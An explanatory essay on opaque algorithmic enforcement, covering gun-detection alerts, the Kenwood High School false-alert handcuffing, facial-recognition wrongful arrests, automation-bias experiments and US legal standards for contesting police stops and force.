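# Opaque Algorithms and Physical Force: Contesting and Auditing Automated Enforcement Decisions

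## What is an algorithmic enforcement decision, and what makes it opaque?

An enforcement decision is a decision to stop, search, detain, restrain or use force against a person in the name of law or security. Police officers, school guards and prison staff have long based such decisions on what they saw or what a witness told them. An enforcement decision is algorithmic when software supplies part of the grounds for it. That software is usually a threat-assessment model, which turns data about a person, object or scene into a score or alert meant to indicate danger. Examples include camera software that detects guns, microphone networks that detect gunfire, face recognition that compares passers-by with a watch list, and risk scores computed from police or prison records.

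An algorithmic enforcement decision is opaque when the people it affects, or the people who must review it, cannot find out how it was made. Opacity has its gravest consequences when the decision leads to an automated use of force. This includes force applied by a machine and force applied by people who would not have acted without the machine's output. In most known cases up to late 2026, officers or guards used force after receiving an alert.

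### One alert, from camera to handcuffs

Gun detection on security cameras illustrates the whole chain well because one vendor, ZeroEyes, has publicly described most of the steps. (A vendor is a company that builds or sells such a system to the agency that uses it.) The chain starts with a sensor or, in some other systems, a record, such as a number plate on a list of stolen cars. Here the sensor is an ordinary camera that the school or transit agency already owns, and where people point it limits what the software can detect. ZeroEyes's rule of thumb is that an object must fill at least 0.1% of the pixels in the frame, in adequate light. In a frame of 1920 by 1080 pixels, that is about 2,070 pixels, or a square about 45 pixels wide. At that size, a handgun and a dark telephone can look much alike.

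The model takes the pixels as input and processes them without human involvement. A typical detector is a neural network, which performs a long series of multiplications and additions using millions of adjustable numbers called parameters. A training program has tuned these parameters on labelled pictures. The detector outputs a box around part of the frame and a score, such as 0.83, for how closely the contents resemble the guns in those pictures. This score is not a reliable probability unless someone has checked it against real outcomes.

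The next step is the threshold, the score above which the software raises an alert by itself. People set it in advance for every scene the cameras will record, and nobody reconsiders it for a particular student in a particular corridor. A lower threshold detects more guns but also flags more harmless objects, such as umbrellas. ZeroEyes describes its priority as "maximizing detection confidence before minimizing false positives" and relies on its analysts to filter out the errors. The company therefore tolerates more false alerts at this stage (alerts about a person or scene that posed no threat) in order to miss fewer weapons.

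In human review, a person looks at the individual case for the first time and checks the system's output before anyone acts on it. ZeroEyes sends every alert to its operations centre, where military and police veterans examine the image. If an analyst agrees that it shows a gun, they click "dispatch" to send the alert to the customer's chosen security contact, as a company representative explained in Vision Systems Design's *PA Transit Authority to Deploy AI Gun Detection System*. The centre also calls the emergency number directly, according to ZeroEyes' *Gun Detection Is Only the Beginning*. The company says its fastest alerts take three to five seconds. Its representative said the review is meant to ensure that "zero false alarms" reach the customer, which is the vendor's aim and not a measured result.

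Officers or guards then arrive and choose whether to watch, question, draw a weapon or handcuff someone. They make that choice after being told that someone at the address has a gun, information they did not gather themselves. In 2025, police at Kenwood High School near Baltimore handcuffed a student after another vendor's software flagged a bag of crisps as a possible gun.

People decide where the cameras go, where the threshold sits, whether an alert goes out and what happens on arrival. Software alone produces the score and raises the initial alert, and it also filters out the far more numerous scenes that trigger none. ZeroEyes' *Visual Firearm Detection* reports more than 7 trillion frames analysed and 4,659 notifications to customers between January and the end of October 2026, or roughly one notification for every 1.5 billion frames. No staff could watch that much video, so analysts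 examine only what the software has picked out, and a gun that scores below the threshold never reaches them. The score can be decisive even when a careful analyst has approved the alert, because without it nobody would have looked at that image.

### Three degrees of automation

*A Technical Typology of AI Systems in Public Administration* (Rystrøm, Schmitz and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work that sorts government AI by whether it suggests, offloads or supersedes a human judgement. Enforcement systems can be sorted in roughly the same way, by whether software informs an officer, its alert triggers a response, or a machine applies force itself.

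Rystrøm and colleagues object that sorting systems by role hides technical differences, since a "suggesting" system might produce a single risk score or several paragraphs of text. The same problem arises in policing. A gate that locks automatically can run on three rules that anyone could read, while a tool that only advises can be a black box, a system whose inputs and outputs are visible but whose inner workings are secret or too complex to follow. Physical form is also a poor guide to how autonomous a system is or whether it can lead to force. *Regulating Police Robots* (2023), a survey of the market, found that police robots differ in how far they can carry out tasks without human intervention. Many are walking or flying cameras controlled by a pilot, whereas gun-detection software has no body and can bring armed officers to a classroom door.

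Most police robots and drones in use in late 2026 only **inform an officer**. The fastest growth is in "drone as first responder" programmes, which launch a camera drone from a rooftop when an emergency call comes in. More than 1,000 US public safety agencies had the necessary federal aviation waivers by February 2026, according to a count that TechSpot attributes to the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group. Fewer have working programmes, because a waiver only grants permission. Pilots fly some of these drones, and software increasingly directs them to the address, according to the EFF. Fernández reports in *Called 911?* that New York's drones fly autonomously to selected priority calls, including alerts from ShotSpotter, a network of microphones that detects gunfire, and stream video to officers' phones. One machine's output can thus set another's destination, but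 the officers watching the video still decide how to respond.

The extra information can also spare someone an encounter with police. STL.News' *St. Louis Police Drone Responds to First 911 Call* (2026) describes a flight over a neighbourhood where a caller had reported a man knocking on doors. The remote operators found nobody, a dispatcher confirmed with the caller that the man had left, and the department sent the officers elsewhere.

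Ground robots have similarly modest duties. In Hangzhou, China, 15 humanoid robots have directed traffic around the West Lake since May 2026. *China’s robot traffic police can do almost everything except stop you* (Popa, 2026) reports that when a robot detects a violation, it records the scene and sends the file to a police centre, where a person decides what to do. Miami-Dade County in Florida began a 12-month trial of a self-driving patrol car in October 2025. The car carries thermal cameras and a drone, and police captain Cardona describes it in *When the patrol car drives itself* as a source of live intelligence for officers. More than 60 bomb squads and SWAT teams in the United States and Canada use Spot, a four-legged robot, according to the manufacturer's count in Bloomberg's *Boston Dynamic Robot Dogs Increasingly Used By Police Departments* (2025).

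Private security robots have been less successful. 404 Media's *The Roboguard Revolution is Short-Circuiting*, a joint investigation with Proof News, found at least 21 US deployments since 2015, at least 13 of which had ended. One of them, in a park in Dublin, Ohio, identified no criminal incidents and led to no tickets or arrests.

**Triggering a response.** Gun-detection cameras and gunfire microphones can send police or guards after someone, and so far they affect people's liberty more than the robots do. ZeroEyes alone counted 4,659 notifications in ten months, about fifteen a day, and more than 160 "apprehensions", roughly one every two days. It defines an apprehension as a case in which police or guards found the person behind the alert and physically stopped or detained them, whether or not they were arrested or charged. The figure is good evidence that these alerts regularly end in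 restraint, but it does not show how many of those people were dangerous. None of the company's three totals shows how many alerts its analysts rejected.

**Applying force.** Machines have applied force to people at a human's command. In 2016, Dallas police killed a sniper by using a robot to detonate explosives, the first such killing by US police (Har and Lauer, 2022, *San Francisco police approved to deploy 'killer robots'*). In June 2026, the sheriff's office in Sacramento County, California, published a video of a drone taking a knife from a suspect's hand with a magnet. *Robot Police Officers* (Schneier, 2026) called it a small step towards robot police, but an officer in goggles was flying the drone throughout.

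Several companies and at least one police force have moved closer to arming such machines. EFF reported in June 2026 that Campus Guardian Angel planned school trials in Georgia and Florida that autumn of drones built to swarm around an attacker, crash into him and fire irritants. Axon, a large police supplier, had earlier paused work on a drone with a Taser after a public backlash. Skydio, which sells drones to many US forces, wrote in 2020 that it would put no weapons on its aircraft, but its chief executive, Adam Bry, said in June 2026 that customers should decide. He was answering a question about the military. EFF inferred that his answer also applied to police, which is plausible given how many police contracts Skydio holds.

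In the same month, the New Orleans police website carried a drone manual that allowed weapons with the superintendent's written approval. By 1 July, a version that banned them outright had replaced it. The department told 404 Media that the earlier text was a draft and that it would not arm its drones (*New Orleans Cops Published Policy Document Allowing Weaponized Drones*). Guariglia (2026) writes in *Four Things a Bill Prohibiting Weaponized Police Drones and Robots Must Do* that Americans have no laws to protect them from enforcement by armed police drones and robots, although a federal aviation rule forbids drones to carry a "dangerous weapon".

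No documented case has surfaced of a machine restraining a person without a human decision. Jalopnik's *Robot Dogs Corner Car Break-In Suspect In Apartment Trash Compactor* describes the nearest incident, which took place in an Atlanta parking garage in May 2026. Two unarmed robot dogs from a private security firm followed men who were apparently breaking into cars, and one of the robots kept a man at bay near a trash compactor until police took him into custody. A remote operator was talking to the police through the robot, but it is unclear whether anyone was also steering it. An opinion piece in the Observer in April 2026 called it a worldwide principle that robots observe and humans decide. The known record is consistent with humans making the decisions, though press coverage would miss an incident that neither the agency nor the vendor reported. But robots don't only observe, since one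 had already been used for more than that in Dallas ten years earlier.

### Where opacity comes from

Jenna Burrell identified three sources of opacity in *How the Machine 'Thinks'* (2016): deliberate secrecy, lack of technical training, and complexity beyond what people can reason through. Police procurement adds two practical sources, data that the agency does not hold and models that the vendor changes after the sale. A single system can be opaque in all five ways, and the remedies differ.

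The simplest kind of opacity is secrecy. Someone has the information and withholds it, so disclosure removes the opacity entirely. 404 Media reports that a private company in New Orleans ran a camera network that supplied police with live facial recognition, and that the two cooperated in secret for two years until the *Washington Post* exposed the arrangement in 2025. A person whom officers stopped because of a match during those years could not have known that software was involved. In London, Big Brother Watch (2026), which campaigns against surveillance, complained in *BBC – The Met Police push for a city-wide drone network* that the Metropolitan Police had refused to release any documents on how, why or when it uses its drones, though this is the group's own account of the refusal.

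Disclosure does much less for a reader without technical training. ZeroEyes has said publicly that it puts detection ahead of avoiding false positives. A head teacher or a defence lawyer could easily read that as a promise of accuracy, when in practice it means the software will send more mistakes to the analysts. Giving such readers the source code as well would only give them more material they can't interpret. An expert on their side, or a plain account of what the settings do, would help them more.

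Some algorithms are too complex for even experts to understand. Suppose a weapon detector gives an umbrella a score of 0.83, above its threshold of 0.6. An engineer with access to the entire model can recompute every multiplication behind that score and still be unable to give the kind of reason a court expects, such as "the handle resembled a grip". The calculation spreads over millions of parameters, few of which correspond to anything that people have a word for. Rystrøm and colleagues point out that a hand-coded system can also contain thousands of intersecting rules, more than anyone can hold in mind. Disclosing a complex model lets experts test it, which is valuable, but does not make it understandable. An agency can avoid the problem by buying a glass-box model, which is simple enough for a person to follow every step from input to output. This is realistic for a score built from a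 handful of records, but much less so for live video, where current detectors depend on neural networks.

Sometimes the agency does not have the relevant data. In New Orleans the cameras belonged to the private network, so a request for the police department's own files might miss most of the data. A gun-detection flyer on the Iowa legislature's website, *Proactive Protection from Gun Violence*, includes the promise "We never store data on detections." This is meant to reassure people who worry about privacy, but taken literally, it also means that a person whom police detained by mistake would find no image, score or log to ask for. A disclosure order works only if someone kept the data and the order reaches whoever has them.

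The last source of opacity is that the software changes. ZeroEyes' *Inside the ZOC* (2026) describes a system "purpose-built to detect guns only", while its *Human-Verified Threat Detection*, with totals up to the end of October 2026, also covers knives and intruders. It is unclear whether cameras already in service gained these functions, but ZeroEyes' *Trusted by Design* (2025) lists "Model Improvement" as a regular stage of the work, so customers should expect the software to change. Outsiders may notice a change without learning its cause. A man who often visited the Daxbot patrol robots at a campus in Tempe, Arizona, told Proof News that they had stopped shouting that he was trespassing and now just paused, faced him and moved on slowly. If a lawsuit reaches the vendor a year after an arrest, disclosing the current model will reveal a different system from the one that raised the alert.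 The vendor's contract therefore has to require it to archive each version with the dates it ran.

### Restraint comes before appeal

Opaque software also makes mistakes in welfare offices, but those are easier to remedy. Rystrøm and colleagues give the example of a rule that refuses benefits to anyone out of work for more than six months, which may wrongly exclude women on maternity leave. That error can do real damage, but an appeal can reverse the refusal and back payment can make up much of the loss. The harm from physical restraint is complete within minutes, and it includes the risk that a frightened officer fires. Contesting a decision means challenging it with evidence before someone who can overturn it or award a remedy. By the time a detained person can do this, the handcuffs have usually come off, so a court may award compensation but cannot undo the restraint.

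The order of events in automated enforcement is partly a design choice. Hangzhou's traffic robots, for example, only forward a file, so a reviewer can take some time to correct a mistaken identification before anyone penalises the driver. A gun alert needs a faster response because delay is dangerous if the gun is real. That speed makes the system worth buying, but it also removes the time in which a person might have explained.

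A person who resists a mistaken threat judgment, or tries to disprove it, can make it worse. Someone with a phone in his pocket can prove what it is by taking it out, but officers who expect a gun may read that movement as an attack. A machine that applied force by itself could be even harder to correct. An officer can hear "it's only a phone" and look again, while a restraint robot would respond only to what its designers had built it to measure. If pulling away or raising an arm increased the threat score, struggling against a mistaken restraint would count as further evidence of a threat. This is an inference from how such systems work, as no machine of that kind is known to have restrained anyone.

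Existing remote-controlled machines raise a related dispute over whether distance makes force more or less likely. The Policing Project, a centre at New York University's law school, warns that police may use force more readily on a figure on a screen than on a person in front of them, and that weapons may misfire or be hacked. Guariglia made a similar argument to 404 Media, saying that pressing a button would remove the emotional and physical burden of drawing a nightstick on another person. On the other hand, a robot's operator is not in physical danger and can wait where an officer in the same room might shoot. In Sacramento, the drone went in after the suspect had failed to answer negotiators. Both effects are plausible, and which one dominates depends on whether departments send the machine in place of an officer who would have fired or one who would have stayed outside. The Sacramento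 video does not help to decide this because the drone met no resistance; viewers who commented under Schneier's post noticed that the suspect's hand never tightened on the knife.

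## Does human review stop a wrong alert before someone is restrained?

An appeal comes too late to prevent a mistaken restraint, so vendors and agencies rely on human review to catch the mistake first. On 20 October 2025, reviewers of a gun alert at Kenwood High School, near Baltimore, saw no gun and cancelled the alert within two minutes. Police still arrived seventeen minutes later and handcuffed a 16-year-old who had been eating crisps. In wrongful arrests after facial recognition matches, by contrast, police have acted on the match without checking it properly.

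### Kenwood High School, minute by minute

Taki Allen was outside the school with friends after football practice, waiting for a lift home. The school's cameras send video to Gun Detect, software from the Virginia company Omnilert that searches for objects resembling firearms. Alerts above a threshold go first to Omnilert's monitoring staff, a service for which the county allocates $560,000 a year (Matthews, 2026, *What is Omnilalert?*). Allen and three other students allege in a lawsuit that the software put the probability of a gun at 90% that evening.

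Omnilert's staff agreed with the software. Company spokesman Blake Mitchell told The Baltimore Banner that they verified the image because it "closely resembled a gun being held" and forwarded it within seconds. The school system also received a short video and the camera's location. Baltimore County Public Schools' *October 28, 2025 Staff and Community Update* (2025) describes the rest of the sequence.

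| Time | What happened |
|---|---|
| 7:04 p.m. | Omnilert issues the alert for review. |
| 7:05–7:06 p.m. | The school system's executive director of school safety, a school safety manager and a state "safe schools facilitator" with the county police review the alert and cancel it. |
| 7:17 p.m. | The principal reports the alert to the school resource officer, a police officer assigned to the school. As school hours are over, the officer calls the local precinct. |
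| 7:23 p.m. | The first officer arrives, responding to a report of a suspicious person with a weapon. |

By then Allen had finished his crisps and put the bag in his pocket. He told the Banner that officers pointed guns at him, ordered him to the ground, handcuffed him, bent him over the bonnet of a police car and searched him. They found the crisp bag. The lawsuit, filed on 17 November 2026, alleges that officers forced all four students to their knees at gunpoint, then handcuffed and searched them. A month after the incident, Allen's grandfather said the boy was in therapy and kept away from the benches where he had been sitting.

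Haste doesn't explain the outcome. The reviewers reached the right answer eleven minutes before the principal contacted the resource officer.

### How a cancelled alert reached the police

Under the school system's procedure, its central safety department validates or cancels each alert, and only that department notifies the police. But the software also sends the alerts to other people "for awareness purposes", and any of them can call the police themselves. Fifteen people received the Kenwood alert, five from the school system and ten from the county police, according to The Baltimore Banner's account of a later inquiry by Maryland's inspector general for education.

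The principal, Kate Smith, opened the alert in a text message on her phone. She followed a link to the video, paused it and enlarged the image. The cancellation also came by text, and investigators found that zooming in on the image could make a user miss it. Smith told them she had also tried to contact safety staff, though it is unclear whether she did so before or after reporting the alert. She noticed the cancellation only after police told her they had cleared the school grounds.

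The lawsuit alleges that Smith sent the resource officer a screenshot of the original footage. If so, the screenshot could not show the officer whether the alert had been cancelled. Reviewers can change an alert's status for everyone who views it in the Omnilert system, but they cannot update or recall a screenshot or a spoken report.

The county police could have noticed the mistake, because their own safe schools facilitator had helped cancel the alert. Yet the precinct sent officers to a report of a suspicious person with a weapon. If the officers heard only that description, they did not know that the report began with a camera or that three people had already rejected it. According to WMAR, a Baltimore television station, the inspector general's office warned that the school system loses control over alert notifications once the police are involved.

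The rules may not have been clear even to the people in charge of them. A school system spokesperson initially said that Smith, the principal, had followed protocol by alerting the resource officer, but later that week said that administrators were expected to work directly with central security staff. Julian Jones, a county councilman and former fire chief, told The Baltimore Banner that very bad outcomes involve "multiple failure points". That explanation fits the evidence better than blaming Smith, who believed there was a gun at her school.

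Charles County, also in Maryland, bought the same software but sends its alerts only to the security team. Jason Stoddard, who runs school security there, told the Banner that "Principals are not security experts". His staff review an alert before involving police, and in most cases he can send the principal a picture, ask who the student is and call the parents if the object was a toy. Under this arrangement, an alert can't reach police by the route the Kenwood alert took. Stoddard also says his district has had no false positives, but this is weaker evidence for the arrangement because he evidently doesn't count toy guns as mistakes and his district is much smaller than Kenwood's.

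Restricting alerts can delay a school's response to a real gun. A principal who is alerted immediately can lock doors and move students while the security team is still reviewing the image. Carder (2026), in *Can AI Technology Really Stop School Violence Before It Happens?*, mentions a detection system in one district that identified six real firearms. One compromise would be to alert the principal immediately but require any call to the police to go through the security team, unless the caller can see the weapon directly.

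A school can also respond to an alert without singling anyone out. At Lawton Chiles Middle School in Oviedo, Florida, a weapon detection system mistook a student's clarinet for a gun and set off a "Code Red" lockdown. OECD's *AI Weapon Detector Triggers False Lockdown at Florida School*, a machine-generated entry in an incident monitor, describes the lockdown as automatic but does not record whether anyone checked the image first. It mentions alarm among students and staff but no physical injury. A lockdown disturbs far more people than a police stop, but it does not require officers to confront a particular child. At Parkville High School, another false Omnilert alert led staff to move students, according to the AI Incident Database.

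### What "working as intended" leaves out

Spokespeople for Omnilert and the school system told the Banner that the technology had worked as intended at Kenwood. This is true in the narrow sense that the software flagged an object it scored as a likely gun, people looked at the picture, and the school system's reviewers dismissed the alert.

The claim omits that Omnilert's own reviewers got it wrong. Mitchell defended them by saying the object looked like a gun to most people, even those who knew it wasn't one. He would not release the image, citing the company's privacy policy. Police showed it to Allen, who said it looked like a bag of crisps. The school system's reviewers, who had the video as well as the image, decided within two minutes that there was no gun. Without the image, outsiders cannot judge whether the vendor's staff made an understandable mistake or were careless.

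The claim also covers only what happens until the vendor hands over the alert. Kenwood counts as a success by that standard, because the customer quickly received an alert about a possible threat and assessed it. But the standard doesn't measure whether human review prevents wrong alerts from leading to restraint, as it is supposed to. An agency that counted how many alerts ended with someone in handcuffs, and how many of those people were armed, would measure this and would record Kenwood as a failure.

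Figures from the inspector general's inquiry suggest that human review removes many bad alerts. Omnilert's monitoring filtered out 96% of the objects that the software flagged in Baltimore County. Of the alerts that reached the schools between November 2023 and November 2025, fewer than 1% required police notification. At these rates, of every 10,000 objects the software flags, about 400 reach the schools and fewer than four require police notification.

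The students' lawsuit uses the second figure to claim that more than 99% of alerts were false positives. Matthews points out that this doesn't follow, because some of those alerts showed replica weapons or objects that deserved a closer look. The figures also don't show how often reviewers were right to reject an alert, and they exclude any gun the software missed. In a separate lawsuit, a student injured in a fatal shooting at Antioch High School in Nashville in January 2025 alleges that Omnilert's software failed to detect the attacker's handgun. No court has ruled on that allegation. If it is true, reviewers couldn't have corrected the error because they never received an alert.

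### The inspector general's inquiry

Maryland's inspector general for education opened an inquiry after several people complained about Omnilert. Some called the system ineffective, and others said its algorithm singled out disadvantaged students and students of colour. Allen is Black, and his grandfather, Lamont Davis, suspected racial bias. The inspector general's office sent its findings to the county's superintendent in November 2025.

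The Maryland Office of the Inspector General for Education's *Annual Report 2025* (2025) describes the office's usual method as examining records and interviewing witnesses. The office has 16 staff, including investigators and auditors, and works mostly on fraud, waste and mismanagement. It can subpoena witnesses and compel the production of any information reasonably related to an inquiry, and its remit includes private companies that do business with school systems.

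The investigators established who had received the alert, how the principal missed the cancellation and how many earlier alerts had required a police response. Staff told them that principals had received in-person instruction before the system went live, but they could not verify this because the school system produced no attendance logs. The investigators found that there had been only a few meetings about the alert system and no individual training.

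The office concluded that Omnilert "did not show any bias", reasoning that the software does not consider a person's race or gender and looks only at a moving object. That is relevant to whether anyone designed the software to treat Black students differently, but it does not rule out a difference in error rates. The contrast between an object, a hand and the background affects what a detector can distinguish. If its training pictures contained few dark-skinned hands holding telephones or crisp packets, the detector could make more mistakes about such hands even without any data labelled "race".

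Investigators could test for bias by filming people with different skin tones holding the same objects in the same light and comparing the scores. They could also sort past false alerts by the race of the person in the picture. The Banner's detailed account of the findings mentions neither of these tests, nor any other test of the model. WMAR reported that the investigators found no evidence of bias, which does not mean they tested for it and found none.

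Davis also asked whether the principal would have alerted the authorities if his grandson and the boy's teammates had been white. Testing the software could not answer that question. An investigator would have to compare what staff did after alerts about students of different races.

The inquiry's explanation of the alert has a similar weakness. Investigators wrote that the perceived threat came from the movement, position and angle of Allen's hand, and that the software had not simply mistaken a crisp packet for a weapon. Mitchell blamed the lighting, the colouring of the bag and the way Allen held it. The school system says all alerts concern "objects, not individuals", but Omnilert has advertised that its software recognises a gun together with "physical behavior consistent with gun violence". If posture raises the score, the alert is partly a judgement about how a person stands and moves.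 These explanations all plausibly describe the picture, but someone would have to change the hand, the bag or the light and run the image again to find out which feature affected the model's output.

The office recommended that the school system review how many people receive alerts, have staff view alerts in the Omnilert app, where everyone sees the same format, and train school executives and police twice a year. The school system accepted the recommendations and said that it had already retrained administrators and its police partners. These are sensible changes to how people relayed the Kenwood alert. As the press accounts describe them, none would change the software, its threshold or the vendor's monitoring staff, so the same picture might well produce the same alert again.

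The four students are suing Omnilert, the county, school officials and police officers for damages. They also want a court to bar the use of Omnilert until the county has adequate verification procedures and training. *Students sue Baltimore County schools after AI weapons detection mistook chips* (Griffith, 2026) quotes their complaint that officials introduced the technology "with no standards or protocols to protect against false Alerts". The published timeline contradicts the literal wording, since a protocol existed and reviewers followed it. The students have a stronger argument that the protocol did nothing to stop people outside the review from acting on the alert.

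### Facial recognition and the missing check

A gun alert allows a few minutes for review. Police who receive a facial recognition match for a past crime may have days or weeks, which should make human review much more reliable, but they do not always use that time.

On 14 July 2025, officers arrested Angela Lipps at her home in Tennessee on charges of bank fraud in North Dakota. Facial recognition software had picked her out from billions of photographs taken from the internet. She had never been to North Dakota and had proof that she was in Tennessee at the time of the fraud. She spent 163 days in custody before a judge dismissed the charges on 24 December. Vagle (2026) recounts the case in *AI Agnotology, Cognitive Surrender, and Policing Accountability* and notes that the jail released her into the northern winter in the summer clothes she had on when she was arrested. Police in North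 Dakota admitted "a few errors", including their reliance on a partner agency's AI tools, and changed their policy. They apologised for the effect on public trust, but not to Lipps.

By April 2026, the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) had counted more than a dozen wrongful arrests due to police reliance on facial recognition, according to Vagle. Salon's *AI is automating injustice in American policing* refers to "scores" of people but gives no count. The true figure is probably higher than the ACLU's, since a case becomes public only if someone discovers that software was involved. Calculating an error rate would also require the number of searches and correct arrests.

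A second look at the photographs is a poor safeguard in these cases. The software ranks faces by how closely they resemble the suspect, so the officer sees the most convincing lookalikes in its database. Among billions of photographs, an innocent stranger can resemble the suspect very closely. An officer who sees a resemblance has mostly confirmed that the software found a similar face. Analysts who review gun alerts have a milder version of this problem.

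A useful check therefore needs evidence that did not come from the match. The software's manufacturer said that trained professionals must corroborate a match independently. In Lipps's case, investigators could have asked where she was on the day of the fraud. Her alibi could have shown them that the match was wrong, even if they did not know why the software made it. Such a check can work even if Salon's article is right to doubt that a human can effectively audit a machine whose internal logic is often invisible.

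Vagle makes a broader argument about why such checks fail. His title refers to agnotology, the study of how people deliberately produce ignorance. He argues that AI tools hide their workings and present a single "best" answer, which discourages officers from looking for others. Officers then defer to the tool, and when the answer proves wrong, their department can blame software that nobody can inspect. He calls the deference "cognitive surrender" and the result an "accountability sink".

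The Lipps case supports much of Vagle's argument, especially his account of the excuses made afterwards. Other parts apply less well to threat detection. He relies heavily on chatbots flattering their users and on our tendency to mistake fluent language for intelligence, but a gun alert is a picture and a facial recognition match is a list of faces. He also acknowledges that some policing organisations see automation as a way to increase accountability, but predicts, without measuring it, that the problems will outweigh most of the benefits.

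### Experiments on following a machine's advice

Automation bias is the tendency to prefer information from an automated system over other sources, including one's own senses. Much of the early evidence came from aviation, where pilots have trusted automated systems over their own judgement with fatal results. Experiments involving faces, officials and chatbots help distinguish several meanings of the term.

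Howard, Rabbitt and Sirotin (2020), in *Human-Algorithm Teaming in Face Recognition*, asked 376 volunteers to rate the similarity of pairs of faces. Some volunteers first saw an earlier decision, labeled as a computer's or a human's, about whether the two pictures showed the same person, while others saw none. Seeing an earlier decision shifted the ratings toward it by a full step on the response scale.

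The volunteers could tell matching pairs from non-matching pairs equally well with and without labels, but a "match" label led them to require less resemblance before calling two faces a match. A careful reviewer could therefore still approve a false match. The effect was the same whether the label came from a computer or a person, even though the volunteers trusted human face matching less. When one reviewer hands a case to another, the words "a colleague has verified this" can therefore bias the next person just as a software score can.

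Alon-Barkat and Busuioc (2023), in *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making*, looked for automation bias in three experiments in the Netherlands and did not find it. The first two experiments had 605 and 904 participants, and the third had 1,345 civil servants. Participants who received advice from an algorithm were no more likely to follow it than those advised by a human expert. In the second experiment, participants followed advice more readily when it matched a stereotype about the person's group, regardless of its source. The civil servants did not show this pattern. They took part soon after a national scandal over a discriminatory algorithm in the childcare benefits system, which the researchers think had made them more alert to the danger.

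This result counts against the claim that people defer to advice because it comes from a machine. It does not show that officials correct bad advice, because the study compared machine advice with advice from a human expert, whom participants might also have followed too readily. Together with the face-matching study, it suggests that seeing an answer first influences people strongly, and that whether a machine supplied it matters less.

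The phrase "cognitive surrender" comes from Shaw and Nave's working paper *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* (2026), on which Vagle draws. They gave 1,372 people reasoning puzzles whose obvious answer is wrong and let many of them consult an AI assistant. The researchers secretly controlled whether the assistant answered correctly. In the first of three experiments, access to a correct assistant raised accuracy by about 25 percentage points compared with working alone, and access to a faulty one lowered it by about 15. Using the assistant also made people more confident, even when it had misled them. Time pressure in the second experiment, and payment for correct answers with feedback in the third, changed overall performance but did not eliminate the pattern.

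These experiments show how easily a wrong answer can displace a person's own reasoning, but police work differs from puzzles in ways that could make people more or less likely to accept a wrong alert. A trained analyst who rejects images all day has far more practice at saying no. But dismissing a real gun risks lives, which gives an officer a powerful reason to go along with an alert. None of the three studies tested people deciding whether to send armed officers to a school.

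Evidence from Baltimore County shows that human reviewers don't always defer to the software, at least when examining alerts is their main task and they expect most alerts to be wrong. Omnilert's monitoring filtered out 96% of what the software flagged, and at Kenwood the school system's reviewers overruled both the software and Omnilert's staff. Many of the rejected images were presumably easy to dismiss, so the 96% rate is weak evidence of how reviewers handle a convincing image.

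### When review can prevent a restraint

Reviewers need **information that the software did not select or supply**. At Kenwood, the accompanying video gave some context beyond the flagged image. In Charles County, security staff can ask a principal who the student is. San Francisco police could have read the number plate themselves before they held Denise Green at gunpoint over a plate reader's mistake. The face-matching experiment also suggests that reviewers should record their own judgement before they see a score or a colleague's verdict, although this would slow them slightly.

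**Time** for review helps only if someone uses it to check the facts. Two minutes were enough at Kenwood because the reviewers had a narrow question that they could answer from a video. Police in the Lipps case had much longer and still failed to find out where she had been. When an alert is for a possible gun, the agency has to weigh each extra minute of review against the chance that the threat is real, which depends on how often its gun alerts are correct. It can reduce the risk of waiting by sending officers towards the school while the review continues, provided that they know the alert is unconfirmed and that someone can call them back.

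Reviewers also need **authority over the response to an alert**. At Kenwood they could cancel an alert in the Omnilert system, but that did not stop the principal from telephoning or the precinct from dispatching officers. For a cancellation to be binding, police dispatchers would have to check the alert's status with the safety department before sending anyone, and officers already on their way would have to hear about any change. Reviewers would also need protection, because someone who expects blame for every missed gun but none for a teenager in handcuffs has good reason to approve doubtful pictures.

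Officers at the scene are the last people who can review the alert, and they can see the person. By the time officers reached Allen, the bag in the picture was empty and in his pocket, and he says he put his hands up. The county police maintain that their officers "responded appropriately and proportionally based on the information provided at the time". But the department's own facilitator had helped to reject that information seventeen minutes before the first officer arrived.

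## Why is an opaque system harder to contest than a police officer?

American courts, like the Kenwood officers' department, judge police by the information they had at the time, so a wrong alert can lead officers to restrain someone and then help excuse the restraint. A person wrongly stopped by an officer can demand the facts behind the stop, have a court review the use of force, question the officer, look into the officer's record and sue. Each of these options is less useful when a model supplied the grounds for the stop, even though a model could in principle be easier to examine than a person.

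### What a person can demand of an officer

The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution forbids unreasonable searches and seizures, and stopping someone counts as a seizure. In *Terry v. Ohio* (1968), reprinted in Oregon State University's *Exceptions to the Warrants Rule*, a Cleveland detective had watched two men walk past the same shop window and peer in about a dozen times. He lacked the evidence for an arrest, but the Supreme Court ruled that he could stop and frisk them because he had specific facts to justify his suspicion, which a hunch would not have done. Anyone police stop on suspicion can therefore ask what the officer saw and argue that it was innocent or never happened.

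Some alerts make the same kind of claim, such as "this number plate belongs to a stolen car" or "this boy is holding a gun", which someone can check by looking. A risk score gives a conclusion without the facts behind it. Winters's *Layered Opacity* describes how Chicago police scored people by their likelihood of being involved in a shooting, whether as victim or attacker, and began citing the scores in arrest reports to justify arrests. The inputs included how many times the person had been shot, so one man could score highly for attacking people and another partly for being attacked, and neither could tell from the score alone why his was high. Chicago started to phase out the scores in 2019, after evaluations found them of little use in preventing crime.

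A forecast about a place contains even less information about the person. The ACLU of Washington (2022) reports that in 2015, police in Manchester, New Hampshire, beat 18-year-old Connor Deleire's head against a patrol car, used a stun gun on him and pepper-sprayed him. He had been sitting in a friend's parked car. The group, which campaigns against such software, attributes this to an algorithm that had predicted that crime was likely in the area. The police may have had other reasons, but if the forecast was the main one, Deleire had no observation about himself to dispute.

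U.S. courts judge a police officer's use of force by a standard the Supreme Court set in *Graham v. Connor* (1989). Dethorne Graham, a diabetic, went into a shop in Charlotte, North Carolina, for orange juice but hurried out because the queue was too long. An officer found this suspicious and stopped the car Graham was in. Other officers handcuffed Graham, ignored his friend's explanation and left him with a broken foot. The Court held that force should be judged from the viewpoint of a reasonable officer at the scene, with allowance for split-second decisions. Chang (2022), in *Who Is the Reasonable Police Officer?*, notes that critics find this test vague and too deferential to the police. Still, it gives courts a standard for an officer's conduct, whereas they have no settled view of how often a reasonable gun detector may mistake an object such as an umbrella for a rifle.

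In court, a lawyer can ask a police officer how far away he stood, how dark it was and why his report differs from the video. Moore, Gill and colleagues (2025), in *Concerning the Responsible Use of AI in the US Criminal Justice System*, call an opaque system "a witness they cannot cross-examine". Lawyers can still question the people who make and use the software. According to the ACLU of Washington, a representative of ShotSpotter, the gunfire-detection company, admitted at a 2016 trial that the company often reclassified other sounds as gunshots when police customers asked. But an officer who received only a score can't explain how the system produced it.

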